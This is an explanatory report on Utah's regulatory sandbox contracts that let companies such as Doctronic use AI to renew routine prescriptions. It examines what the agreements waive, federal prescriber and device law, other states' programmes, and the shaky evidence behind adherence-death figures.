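# Delegating Routine Clinical Authority to AI under State Regulatory Sandboxes

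## Who may prescribe, and what a regulatory sandbox is

In the United States, only a licensed person can authorise a prescription drug, and each state decides who qualifies. Utah has signed contracts that temporarily set aside parts of its licensing law, letting a few named companies use AI to renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, to start some treatments for acne. The contracts are part of a regulatory sandbox, a state programme that lets a company operate for a limited time, under supervision, with certain rules relaxed. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs the sandbox. The Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which enforces the licensing laws, co-signs the clinical contracts.

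### A prescription that has run out

A woman in rural Utah who has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for six years might ask for a refill at the pharmacy and learn that her prescription has expired. The pharmacist contacts the prescribing doctor's office and waits. Someone there opens her chart, checks when the doctor last saw her and passes the request on. The doctor then either signs it or asks her to come in.

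Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, described this bottleneck in its proposal to the state, which is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, the document carries signatures from October 2025. Doctronic wrote that clinicians often renew such prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The company was arguing for permission, so its account is hardly neutral, but it does show that the AI takes over the decision made at the doctor's office, while the pharmacist still dispenses the drug.

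Under the agreement, our patient can go to Doctronic's website instead. Before the software discusses her prescription, it must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the old bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. If the records conflict, her case goes to a clinician. This would happen, for example, if the bottle is labeled 10 milligrams but the network shows that her doctor raised the dose to 20 in the spring. If the records agree, the AI asks why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working and what side effects she has noticed. It also asks about other medicines and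 supplements, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests she was due to have. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point. In the pilot's first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system and can send it back to a company doctor.

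Patients must start the process themselves, online, with a camera. Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that this may exclude people uncomfortable with the technology and does not help with lapsed prescriptions discovered only at the pharmacy. Yet Doctronic itself used such a lapse as its example of the burden on pharmacists.

### Renewals, refills and first prescriptions

When a doctor prescribes 90 tablets with three refills, that one decision covers about a year. The pharmacist dispenses each refill without anyone having to reconsider the treatment. Once the refills are gone or the prescription has expired, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue a drug she already takes. To grant it, a person or an AI has to judge that the drug is still right for her. Utah officials and most journalists call this a "refill" too, which makes the AI's task sound more clerical than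 it is.

An initial prescription starts a treatment the patient is not already receiving. The prescriber must make a diagnosis, or at least form a view of what is wrong, and then choose a drug. A renewal relies on an earlier clinician's judgment for both. Changing a dose means reconsidering that choice, which is why the Doctronic agreement excludes dose changes as well as new prescriptions.

A controlled substance is a drug that the federal government regulates more tightly because people may misuse it or come to depend on it. Examples include opioid painkillers, stimulants used for attention disorders, and sedatives such as alprazolam. To prescribe them, a clinician needs a federal registration as well as a state licence. This category overlaps with the others, since a request to continue alprazolam is a renewal, just like a request to continue lisinopril. According to the Utah Office of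 Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances.

### Licences and scope of practice

States, not the federal government, license clinicians. An applicant shows the required degree, passes examinations and receives a licence that the state can later restrict or revoke. In many states a board drawn largely from the profession makes those decisions. In Utah the Division makes them and the medical board advises it. The board therefore could not suspend the Doctronic pilot itself in April 2026, when 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to do so. The directors of the Division (DOPL) and the Office (OAIP) declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

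A licence also comes with a scope of practice, the clinical acts that the law lets a given profession perform. Physicians have a very wide scope, so a psychiatrist may legally treat a rash. Other professions have narrower limits, which legislatures sometimes change, usually over the objections of the profession already doing the work. A state can relax these laws. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, pointed to "our scope of practice and our professional practice laws" when Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) asked about the state's part in regulating care.

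States reserve prescribing for licensed clinicians because patients can rarely judge a drug for themselves and may not feel the harm it is doing. Lisinopril can injure a fetus and can raise potassium to a harmful level, so a woman who has done well on it for years may need to stop because of a pregnancy test or a blood result. Licensing requires training before anyone prescribes and gives the state a person to discipline if the prescribing goes badly. Software has no degree and no licence to lose, so a state that wants to let it prescribe has to find substitutes for both the training and the discipline.

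Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law, and it leaves the states to decide who that is. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah officials waived those requirements. The claim about the waiver is too broad. The Office says its agreements cover only Utah's practice laws and rules, and a state cannot waive a federal law.

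### The four kinds of nonphysician prescriber

Physicians lost their monopoly on prescribing long before anyone proposed letting software do some of it. Four other professions are useful comparisons for AI.

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a graduate degree and national certification in a field such as family or psychiatric care. About half the states, including Utah, let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe on their own licence. The others require an agreement with a physician or supervision by one.

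A physician assistant completes two to three years of general medical training, which is shorter than a doctor's but similarly structured, and can prescribe most of the drugs a doctor can. Physician assistants traditionally work under a supervising or collaborating physician, but several states, including Utah, have loosened that requirement.

Pharmacists hold a doctorate in pharmacy and mostly dispense drugs that others prescribe. Their own power to prescribe is narrower than a physician's. It usually requires a written agreement with a physician or a statewide protocol for particular products, such as birth control or naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

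A prescribing psychologist has a doctorate in psychology, has trained further in how drugs act on the mind, and has prescribed under supervision. Only a few states, including Utah, let these psychologists prescribe, and only psychiatric drugs.

Doctronic mentions all four in its proposal. It argues that Utah had widened their authority in recent years to relieve physicians, that problems remained, and that AI was therefore a reasonable next thing to try. It does not address the fact that each earlier expansion gave authority to people who had trained for it and held their own licences, whereas Doctronic was asking for that authority without a licence.

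Under the signed agreement's wording, the AI could renew our patient's lisinopril prescription even if a nurse practitioner wrote it, because the agreement covers drugs that any "licensed healthcare provider" has prescribed. The Office's later FAQ, however, describes the pilots as continuing what a licensed physician ordered.

### From financial sandboxes to Utah's Office

Regulatory sandboxes came from financial regulation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016, so that firms could try new products on a limited number of real customers before meeting every requirement. Utah had its own version for financial products, which *H.B. 217* (2021) defines as a programme that allows a person to "temporarily test an innovative product or service on a limited basis" without the licence state law would otherwise require. The Utah Legislature (2021) also set up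 a general sandbox under a new Office of Regulatory Relief. So the state was already used to suspending licensing rules for trials before AI was involved. Trials are harder to allow in medicine, because a regulator can order a firm to refund a fee but cannot reverse an injury such as kidney damage. The Office states in its FAQ that the worse the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing it is to allow a test.

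The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office inside the state's Department of Commerce. StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* reports that Governor Spencer Cox signed the law in March 2024 and the Office began work in May. Its main instrument is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between a company, the Office and the agency that regulates the activity. The agreement permits a use of AI despite a law or rule that might prevent it. The Office cannot grant one alone, and only the legislature or the agency can change the underlying rule.

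A company that wants an agreement must convince the Office that it has the technical skill and money to run the test, that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a workable plan for monitoring those risks. The test must also be small and short enough for the risks involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* lists what the contract must specify, including the number and kind of users and the exact rule it adjusts. The first term can last no more than 12 months. As amended in 2026, the statute allows two 12-month extensions, although the Doctronic contract, which predates the amendment, provides for only one.

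Boyd explained the reasoning to Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Applicants bring products that current law blocks or leaves in doubt, and argue that legislators probably did not mean to block them. The Office treats each agreement as a way to learn, and reports its findings to the legislature every year. A mitigation agreement covers one company's product for a defined set of tasks, and the Office can end it at any time for any reason. A nurse practitioner's licence, by contrast, covers a whole field of practice and lasts for a career, with periodic renewal.

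Arizona and Texas had already created AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one, when Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### The clinical pilots

Utah's first mitigation agreement went to ElizaChat, a wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers, and another went to Dentacor, which makes a tool for reading dental X-rays. Neither involved drugs. Five later agreements cover prescribing or treatment:

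- Doctronic (signed 23–24 October 2025, announced 6 January 2026) may renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 common drugs. The service has started. About seven months after the announcement, Fierce Healthcare found it still in its first phase. The initial term ran out in October 2026. The Office's FAQ says that any continuation needs a fresh decision and records none, so the pilot's legal standing in December 2026 is unclear.
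- Legion Health (signed after Doctronic and before October 2026) may renew maintenance drugs for mental health, such as common antidepressants, but no controlled substances or antipsychotics. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives neither a signing date nor a start date.
- Nolla Health (announced 5 October 2026) may assess acne in adults and issue initial prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments, the first pilot to go beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) puts the launch in September, but also says that the one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027, which fits a start in early October better.
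- August AI (approval reported 6 October 2026) may authorise routine renewals. It had not started by 8 October.
- Expect Fitness (approval reported 6 October 2026) may draw up exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor physical therapy. It prescribes no drugs, and it too had not started by 8 October.

The announcements described much more autonomy than the AI systems had in practice. In January the state called Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills", and in October Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, wrote that the new pilots could ultimately operate without human review. In the summer of 2026 a physician was still approving every Doctronic renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and the same rule applies to Nolla's first 100 patients.

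## What a sandbox agreement grants and what it cannot waive

In its contract with Doctronic, the Division promises not to enforce certain laws against that one company, which gives Doctronic much less than a licence would. Federal law applies as before. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, complaining that Utah had given "something that is not human a medical license". Utah officials reject the word "license", and the text of the contract supports them.

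### Four ways to let someone prescribe

The woman in rural Utah whose lisinopril has run out could have a nurse practitioner renew it. A nurse practitioner's licence lets her use her own judgment with any patient in her field, and the state normally has to show cause and offer her a hearing before revoking it.

A doctor could also delegate the task. Many clinics let a nurse renew blood pressure drugs under a written protocol, which might cover any patient with a normal potassium result in the past year. The nurse applies the doctor's rule, and the prescription goes out in the doctor's name. If the doctor withdraws the protocol, the nurse can no longer renew the drugs.

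Medical device authorisation covers a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, lets a manufacturer sell a device for a stated purpose, in many cases only after reviewing evidence on its safety and performance. Some insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically have this authorisation, but it does not make them prescribers, and patients still need a clinician's prescription.

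Finally, a regulator can leave a law as it is and promise not to enforce it, usually on conditions. The conduct it prohibits stays unlawful, and the promise does not bind other authorities.

### What Doctronic received

The grant to Doctronic is in Schedule A, which takes up about a page of the contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published. Only paragraph A reads as a permission. It lets Doctronic use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a verified prescription if the patient lives in Utah and the pharmacist holds a Utah licence. Paragraph A does not mention a physician, and on its wording the company authorises the renewal, with the AI as its tool.

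In paragraph B, the Division agrees not to enforce the "unlawful conduct" part of Utah's licensing code, which covers practising a profession without the required licence. The promise applies only to the renewals described in Doctronic's proposal, and only while the company keeps to the agreement.

Paragraph C contains a similar promise about telehealth law, which governs the treatment of patients at a distance. The promise applies only if the AI meets the duties of a human telehealth provider, but the contract softens several of those duties. The state will treat the AI as having documented the patient's history and symptoms if it follows the workflow in the proposal, and as having met the duty on referrals if it follows the escalation protocol. The contract also drops the telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. A woman who renews lisinopril through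 Doctronic therefore cannot rely on that duty to get a record for her own doctor. The Office may have tightened this since. Its undated slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the enhancements to the pilot.

Paragraph D gives the physician named on the prescription some protection. Under Paragraph E, none of the grant applies to Doctronic's other services, such as its $39 video visits with doctors.

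Paragraphs B and C bind only the Division. The contract also preserves the legal remedies of injured patients and of the state and its subdivisions "other than the Division". Practising without a licence can be a crime in Utah, and no prosecutor signed the agreement. A company facing charges would presumably cite paragraph A, and a court might well accept the state's written permission as a defence. But that defence would depend on whether the Office had the power to make the renewals lawful, and in October 2025 the statute was vague on this.

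### The statute before and after May 2026

When Doctronic signed its agreement, Utah law defined regulatory mitigation by listing the terms an agreement could include. An agreement could specify when a company owed users restitution, give it time to correct a violation before penalties, reduce civil fines, or set "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. None clearly lets a company do something the law forbids. The Office had to find that power in the last item, or in a separate provision that kept participants subject to every requirement their agreement did not "expressly" waive or modify. That provision at least implies that an agreement can waive some requirements.

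The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, settled the point, effective 6 May. A mitigation agreement now expressly permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The bill contains no clause about earlier contracts, so Doctronic's original agreement probably still depends on the older wording. Nolla Health's acne pilot, announced five months after the change, has a stronger basis in state law.

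Other amendments moved the programme from testing products towards putting them to use. Lawmakers replaced "development" with "responsible deployment" in its list of purposes. Applicants once had to show that they could responsibly "develop and test" their technology. They must now show that they can develop it, implement it, and use it or supervise its use. The bill also removed the duty of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to work with participants on benchmarks and assess the outcomes. In its FAQ, the Office still says that it and the regulating agency must approve benchmarks before anyone signs, although the current statute does not mention benchmarks.

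The head of each relevant agency must now sign the agreement, whereas the earlier law required only the agency. For the prescribing pilots, that is the director of the Division. Courts, public schools, state-funded universities and local governments can also become parties, so a school district could adjust one of its own rules for a test.

The eligibility test for benefits is easier to pass than the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suggests in its guide to the sandbox. The Office says the likely benefits must outweigh the risks, but under the statute a company need only show potential benefits that "may outweigh" them. A lower threshold is reasonable for an experiment, since nobody yet knows how it will turn out. But it also means a company can enter the sandbox before anyone has found its product safe enough for general use.

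Much of the scrutiny comes from the Utah Office of AI Policy's own procedure, described in its *Regulatory Relief Process*. Staff review a proposal first, then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and the applicant may have to revise it. The applicant must also give the Office a working version to red-team, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. If the product uses generative AI, the applicant must hand over the test cases from its own red-teaming. The Office also collects the customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy before it negotiates the final terms.

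Every agreement must set limits on scope, list the safeguards and state what mitigation the company receives. H.B. 320 added two required terms, the disclosures owed to consumers and the reporting needed for audits. It also loosened the requirement on scope. The earlier law required limits "including" the number and types of users and the geographic area, but under the new law the limits "may include" them. The Office's public guide still lists the number of people who can use the product as a required term of every agreement. Under Doctronic's proposal, the number of patients determines how closely physicians check the AI's work, but the final phase has no maximum number.

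H.B. 320 also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the same parties clarify how a state law or rule applies to an AI product without waiving anything. Suppose a company sells software that collects a patient's answers and drafts a renewal for a doctor to sign, and the company worries that this counts as practising medicine. If the Division agrees that it does not, the company needs no exemption. These agreements expire on the same schedule as mitigation agreements, which is a little odd because the meaning of a law does not normally expire after a year. The statute also leaves unclear whether a competitor with identical software could rely on the same interpretation.

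### ElizaChat's thirty days

Utah's first agreement, signed with ElizaChat in December 2024, granted much less. Teenagers use the company's app to talk about emotions, relationships and personal goals. A conversation about a break-up can easily turn into therapy, which only a licensed therapist may lawfully provide. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to fix the problem if the app inadvertently provided mental health therapy. The company also had to connect the affected users with licensed therapists. Consumer protection law still applied.

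Unlicensed therapy therefore remained prohibited, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* publicly states that the app "does not provide therapy or replace clinicians". The agreement only reduced the consequences of an accidental violation. This fits the older definition of mitigation, which explicitly mentioned cure periods.

A cure period would have been useless to Doctronic, because its whole service is renewing prescriptions, which normally requires a licence. Every renewal would have been a deliberate violation. A cure period would also have done little for patients. ElizaChat can find a student a therapist within the month, but a patient who received the wrong renewal may have taken 30 tablets by then.

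### Who is the prescriber under federal law?

Utah's contract with Doctronic leaves federal law in force, as it has to, because the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. The pilots must therefore comply with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which raises two problems, one about the prescription and one about the software.

Section 503(b) of the Act lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and refill it only if the prescriber authorised refills. When a patient's refills have run out and an AI run by a different company approves more, her original doctor has not authorised them. She therefore needs a new prescription, regardless of what Utah calls the AI's approval. The Act treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded, so the pharmacy would be directly exposed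 to liability if the renewal turned out to be invalid.

States decide whom to license, but they cannot waive the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner. The AI, the company operating it, or the physician named on the prescription must therefore qualify as that practitioner.

Utah could argue that "licensed by law" covers anyone whom state law authorises to prescribe, and that paragraph A authorises Doctronic. This argument is difficult to make because the Office explains in its own FAQ that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession".

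So Utah relies on the physician. According to the same FAQ, a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". This describes delegation, as when the clinic nurse follows the doctor's rule. It is hard to reconcile with paragraph A, under which the company authorises the renewal.

The argument that a physician is the prescriber is strong while a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, because the doctor reads the case the software prepared and makes the decision. The argument is weaker once prescriptions take effect before any doctor has seen the case. Utah could compare this to the standing orders for naloxone that states have used for years, under which a pharmacist supplies the drug to people the signing doctor never meets. But a licensed pharmacist carries out those orders, usually by applying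 a few fixed criteria to one product, while Doctronic's AI has to weigh symptoms, other medicines and recent illness across about 190 drugs. The Doctronic agreement even provides for a physician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber", and it is hard to see what prescribing that physician has done.

Pharmacists have to act on AI-based renewals before the legal questions are settled. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" and "practitioner" already exclude AI unless a legislature adds it, and how a pharmacy in another state should treat one of these renewals. For example, a patient from St. George, in southern Utah, might fill hers in Nevada, where the Division's promise does not bind regulators.

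The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would change section 503(b) to count an AI system as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025. In April 2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reported that a bill of this kind, which it did not name, had not left committee. H.R. 238 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

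Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until Congress acts. This is fair, although a bill is weak evidence by itself, since legislators sometimes propose to spell out what the law already allows. The bill's conditions are more informative, because although it was written to let AI prescribe, it would not help Doctronic without FDA authorisation.

### Is the software a medical device?

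Even if the named physician counts as the prescriber, the software may still need FDA review. Federal law defines a device largely by its intended use, so software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Broadly, the exclusion covers programs that make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the reasoning instead of relying mainly on the program.

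Doctronic fits the exclusion poorly because its AI questions the patient directly and, after the first phase, can send a renewal to the pharmacy without a clinician checking it first. Bressman concludes from the FDA's guidance that the system meets the definition of a device. Nolla seems even less likely to qualify for the exclusion, which does not cover software that analyses medical images, because its system chooses acne treatments partly from pictures of the patient's face.

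Doctronic and Utah reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. States do decide who may practise, but state and federal rules often apply to the same treatment. In robotic surgery, for example, a state licenses the surgeon and the FDA reviews the robot.

Bressman opposes Utah's approach to the pilot, but he makes a better argument for treating this kind of AI differently. The FDA designed its approach for products with narrow, measurable tasks, such as reading CT scans. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a clinician than a glucose monitor. This is a good reason for Congress to write a different law, but Doctronic is still subject to the current one.

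The FDA has mostly avoided the question. Bressman reported in April that the agency had made no public comment on the Utah pilot. Doctronic said it had not communicated with the agency, though Bressman thought this might soon change. In July an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Perrone also reported that the agency had signalled a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said they tried to avoid getting "too deep into the weeds" on regulation.

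In April, The Next Web (2026) described the device question as unanswered. It was still open in October, when Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, discussed Nolla with ASCO AI in Oncology. Gerke asked whether the product is a device, whether it needs FDA review before going on the market and, if so, whether the company had obtained permission before the pilot began. She also asked whether an AI tool can prescribe a topical acne treatment or only licensed human physicians can.

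In its published reply, Utah says its agreements apply only to state practice laws and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. The Office adds that it coordinates with federal partners. This rebuts the charge that Utah has tried to override federal law, but it does not answer Gerke's question about whether the pilots comply with federal law.

The Doctronic agreement requires the company to obtain every permit it needs from federal agencies and show them to the Office on request. The Division's promise in paragraph B lasts only while Doctronic abides by the agreement. If the software needs FDA authorisation and has none, the company is arguably in breach and could also lose its protection under state law. The Office can waive the permit clause in writing, but Doctronic would still have to comply with federal law.

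The FDA's inaction lets the pilots continue for now, but companies cannot rely on it as they can on the Division's promise, which is in a signed contract. The FDA has signed no agreement and could change its approach under a new commissioner or administration.

### Sandboxes in other states

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test AI without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. A test can last up to 36 months, the same total that Utah allows with both extensions. Texas goes further than Utah by barring its attorney general and state agencies, during the test, from punishing a company for breaking a law that the programme has waived. Doctronic's contract contains no such promise from Utah's attorney general. The Texas programme cannot waive the Act's own core prohibitions, which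 include a ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

The other programmes are harder to compare. Arizona opened the country's first state sandbox for financial technology in 2018, allowing tests of up to two years. In 2025 Delaware's legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a sandbox for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The law firm Hooper Lundy now counts both states among those with active sandbox programmes. In July 2026 Perrone listed Wyoming and Texas among the states waiving rules for AI.

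None of these accounts reports that any state other than Utah has authorised AI to prescribe. Hooper Lundy considers authority over clinical AI unsettled in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, and thinks disputes like the one between Utah's medical board and the Office could arise there.

Other legislators want to license AI outright. Perrone reports such bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. A state licence might satisfy the words "licensed by law" in section 503(b) better than Utah's contracts do. The FDA would still have authority over the software if it is a device.

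## When a prescribing decision is routine

Utah began its prescribing pilots with renewals because officials regarded them as routine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes them as "routine, guideline-based" and as administrative work that slows clinics down. A decision might be called routine for several reasons. Clinicians may make it many times a day. A guideline may settle it, so that two competent clinicians with the same facts would nearly always agree. The decision-maker may already have the facts the guideline requires. Or a mistake may do little harm.

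Renewal decisions can be hard even though they are common. When the pilot was announced, the Office said renewals made up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to MeriTalk. That volume explains why a company would want to automate them and why clinics would be glad to hand them over.

Every day, clinics get requests like the one from the woman in rural Utah who takes lisinopril. The guidance is clear that she should continue the drug if her blood pressure is under control and her kidney function and potassium are acceptable. If nobody has tested her blood for two years and her kidneys have begun to fail, the guidance is still clear, but a prescriber cannot apply it without the test result. If she had a normal result from last month, the same request would take a minute. Whether a decision is routine therefore depends on the patient's situation as well as the drug, so a list of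 approved drugs cannot identify the routine cases by itself.

A prescribing decision can be frequent and guideline-based but still dangerous. With apixaban, which prevents blood clots, a patient who has started bleeding internally may die if the drug is continued, and another may have a stroke if it is stopped. Few adults ask for prescription fluoride toothpaste, but it will do little harm to one who doesn't need it. A first prescription can even be more routine than a renewal, since choosing a mild cream for ordinary acne may take less information than renewing lisinopril for the twentieth time.

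For delegation, a prescribing decision is routine if an accepted guideline settles it, the facts the guideline requires are available, and an error would do little harm before someone could correct it. The definition should leave out how often the decision comes up.

### The case for starting with renewals

The argument for letting AI begin with prescription renewals has four premises: patients miss doses while they wait, missed doses harm them, clinicians already give most renewals little individual attention, and software can collect the information the decision requires.

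In a memorandum dated 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. This would help someone whose doctor has just retired. But the Office does not estimate how many missed doses result from expired prescriptions, and research on why people don't take their drugs mostly points to other causes.

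Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, reported that Americans never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. Faster renewals cannot help patients who never filled the prescription. Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman (2021), in *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, found that patients' common reasons for not following a prescription include cost, side effects and doubt that the drug is necessary. In one survey they cite, almost 17% of American respondents aged 55 or over had failed to take medicine as prescribed because of cost. Some patients also let a prescription lapse on purpose. Lisinopril, for example, often causes a dry cough, and a patient who stopped taking it for that reason needs a different drug. Doctronic's AI asks about side effects, so it could catch this.

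According to the Office, Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently using it and the pharmacy has it on file. They can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed, so our patient could leave with at least a month of lisinopril and miss no doses. The premise about waiting is strongest for people who cannot get an appointment within that month.

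### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

To show that missed doses cause harm, the Office cites an estimate that not taking medicine as prescribed, or non-adherence, is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. It attributes the number to the peer-reviewed literature, citing a 2014 review article.

In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who founded a company to improve adherence, describes looking for the original source in 2009, when she wanted the number for a slide. Papers cited other papers, and the last citation led to a volume of national death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that did not mention non-adherence. The CDC compiles those statistics from death certificates, on which doctors cannot enter non-adherence as a cause of death. Firlik used the number anyway,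 because respected journals and competitors were using it, but later dropped it.

The number predates the 2002 CDC volume. Packaging World's *Packaging an Rx for noncompliance?* (1995) attributed it to the Healthcare Compliance Packaging Council, an industry group, and gave it as the number of Americans who die each year from not taking their heart medicine as prescribed. Stuart's *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, an undated article in an old Utah newspaper, credited it to the National Council on Patient Information and Education. That article applied the number to all medicines, and its description of the victims included people who had mixed drugs or taken the wrong dose.

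So people have used the same number for deaths linked to heart drugs and for deaths linked to all drugs. It has stayed the same for more than 30 years, while the population and the number of prescriptions have grown. Its origin is unknown, and it may never have been based on a calculation. Firlik suspects that the real toll is higher, which is possible, but the Office cannot weigh a pilot's risks against a number that nobody can derive.

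Pharmacy Times' *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually?* reports a larger estimate of 275,689 deaths a year, but that figure is for "nonoptimized" drug therapy, which includes more than non-adherence.

Better evidence links taking drugs reliably to living longer, but it is easy to misread. The Coronary Drug Project tested clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, in people who had survived a heart attack. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reports that 15.0% of the patients who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took less. But in the randomised comparison, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group died, a difference that could be due to chance. Scialli and colleagues add that patients who took their placebo reliably also survived better than those who did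 not.

A meta-analysis cited in *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* combined 21 studies and found 44% lower odds of death among patients with good adherence. Scialli and colleagues report the same reduction for adherence to placebo alone. The placebo cannot have caused this reduction. People who take pills reliably probably also look after themselves in other ways, such as exercising or drinking less. Researchers call this the healthy adherer effect, and it can be large.

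Missed doses can still do harm. Randomised trials have shown that blood pressure drugs prevent strokes, so some people who stop taking them will have strokes they could have avoided. The contraceptive pill is an even clearer case. About 0.3% of women who take it perfectly become pregnant in the first year, against 9% of those who take it inconsistently. But adherence to a harmful drug does harm. Scialli and colleagues note that in trials of drugs meant to suppress abnormal heart rhythms, patients with good adherence had almost three times the odds of dying. A faster renewal helps only if the drug is still right for the patient, which a renewal decision is supposed to check.

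### What a dispensing history leaves out

Doctronic's claim that clinicians often renew drugs without much thought has some support. The Office describes covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent tests or vital signs. It concedes that national data on how closely they review each request are limited, and that this way of working contributes to medication errors. A practice that contributes to errors is a poor benchmark for a new service. Covering clinicians can also open the chart when something looks odd, which an AI without chart access cannot do.

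A fairer comparison would be a clinic where nurses or pharmacists renew prescriptions under a written protocol, with access to the patient's chart and fixed limits on how old a blood test can be. The memorandum cites no studies of such clinics, so it offers no evidence on whether strict rules and a full record produce safer renewals than a hurried physician does, or how Doctronic would compare with either.

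Doctronic relies on Surescripts data, which the Office calls a "fill record". The Office calls a full electronic health record a "clinical narrative". The full record may contain kidney and liver tests, several years of blood pressure readings, and an allergic reaction that followed a single dose. It may also show a new diagnosis that the patient does not think to mention, such as bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking a common antidepressant. A hospital may also have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data.

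The AI can find out some of this by asking. Our patient will know if she has been in hospital, but she is unlikely to know her blood creatinine level, which doctors use to judge kidney function. She may not know her blood pressure either. A pharmacist could measure it before renewing lisinopril, as a critic of the pilots told Drug Topics in April, but Doctronic's system could not.

A dispensing history is also weak evidence that someone is taking the drug. Researchers who tested the blood and urine of patients with high blood pressure found at least one prescribed drug missing in 42% of a British group and 31.5% of a Czech one, according to Scialli and colleagues. If such a patient keeps collecting her tablets and tells the AI that all is well, every source it consults will wrongly indicate that she is taking them.

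### The comparison with emergency refills

The Office's best precedent for renewing a drug with limited information is the pharmacist's emergency refill. It cites a legal review showing that most states allow these refills for long-term drugs, except controlled substances, when the pharmacist has tried and failed to reach the prescriber. Arizona and Oklahoma allow them only in a declared state of emergency. Many of these provisions are known as Kevin's Law, after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with type 1 diabetes who died in 2014 after he ran out of insulin over the New Year holiday and could not renew his prescription. His death shows that a lapse in medication can be fatal, but Doctronic could not have renewed his insulin because its list excludes injectable drugs.

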